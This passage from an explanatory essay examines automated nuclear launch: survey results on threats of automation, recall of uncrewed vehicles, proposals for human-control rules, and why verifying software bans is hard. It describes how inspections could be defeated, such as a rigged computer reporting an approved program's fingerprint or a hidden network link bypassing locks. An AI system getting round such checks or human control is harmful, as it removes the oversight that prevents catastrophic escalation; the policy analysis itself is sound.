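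The scenario also told people that the system was real and switched on, which removed the biggest practical difficulty. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It wouldn't share its source code, in case an enemy found a weakness, and it would have a strong incentive to bluff, since a convincing bluff brings the benefit without the danger. They think even an uncertain threat might frighten people enough to matter, but the surveys can't confirm this because they didn't vary the uncertainty.

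The results also do not show that leaders will automate their weapons. Most leaders like to keep control of important decisions, and the public's fear of accidents suggests one reason a government making threats might hesitate. The temptation to automate is probably strongest for a government that is losing a war or expects an enemy to kill its leaders.

The experiments concern an automated launch decision, and their logic doesn't apply to a vehicle that nobody can recall. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by giving in. In the survey, NATO could stay safe by keeping its aircraft at home. Once a torpedo without a receiver is on its way, giving in can't prevent the attack. A government that wanted to blackmail others with a Poseidon at sea would therefore want a way to stop it. If the government left out a recall link, its reasons would be military, such as keeping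 the vehicle hidden and denying the enemy access through the link.

### Turning pledges into rules

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He wants the main nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans would help even if nobody could inspect any software, because leaders with more time have less use for a machine that decides quickly.

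Chinese and American experts have proposed more specific rules. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

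A definition would be more useful for uncrewed vehicles if it named all four points of control. Governments could promise, for example, that no warhead will arm during a long voyage without a human decision made after departure. The United States and Russia notify each other before certain missile launches, as do China and Russia, and the European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a three-way version. Governments could extend this practice by giving notice when they send out an uncrewed nuclear vehicle for a test and reporting at once if they lose one. Such notices would prevent some misunderstandings without revealing any code.

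Schwartz and Horowitz propose a treaty banning automated nuclear launch that would require each country to write the ban into its own law. They expect compliance to be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify.

A person can copy or replace software in minutes without changing anything visible. Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes used the same launchers and radar, so a photograph of a battery would not have shown which mode was on.

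Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one instruction, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the installed copy. But they would need to trust the computer that produced the second fingerprint, since a rigged one could report the approved program's number while running a different program. The owners could also install a different program after the inspectors left. And a country that let its rivals read the original program closely enough to approve it would be revealing weaknesses they could attack.

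Physical safeguards are easier to inspect. Pravda.Ru lists some that experts have suggested, including two-key mechanical locks and "data diodes", which let information flow in only one direction. With a data diode, an AI system could send its analysis to a command centre but not receive anything from the launch controls. An inspector can see that a lock works and trace the wires on both sides of it.

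An inspector can't easily establish that no other route connects a computer to the missiles. A command network has many sites and radio links, and one hidden connection could bypass every lock. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to almost the whole network, which no nuclear power is likely to give them. A government that truthfully denies having an automatic launch system is therefore as hard to believe as one that truthfully threatens to use it.
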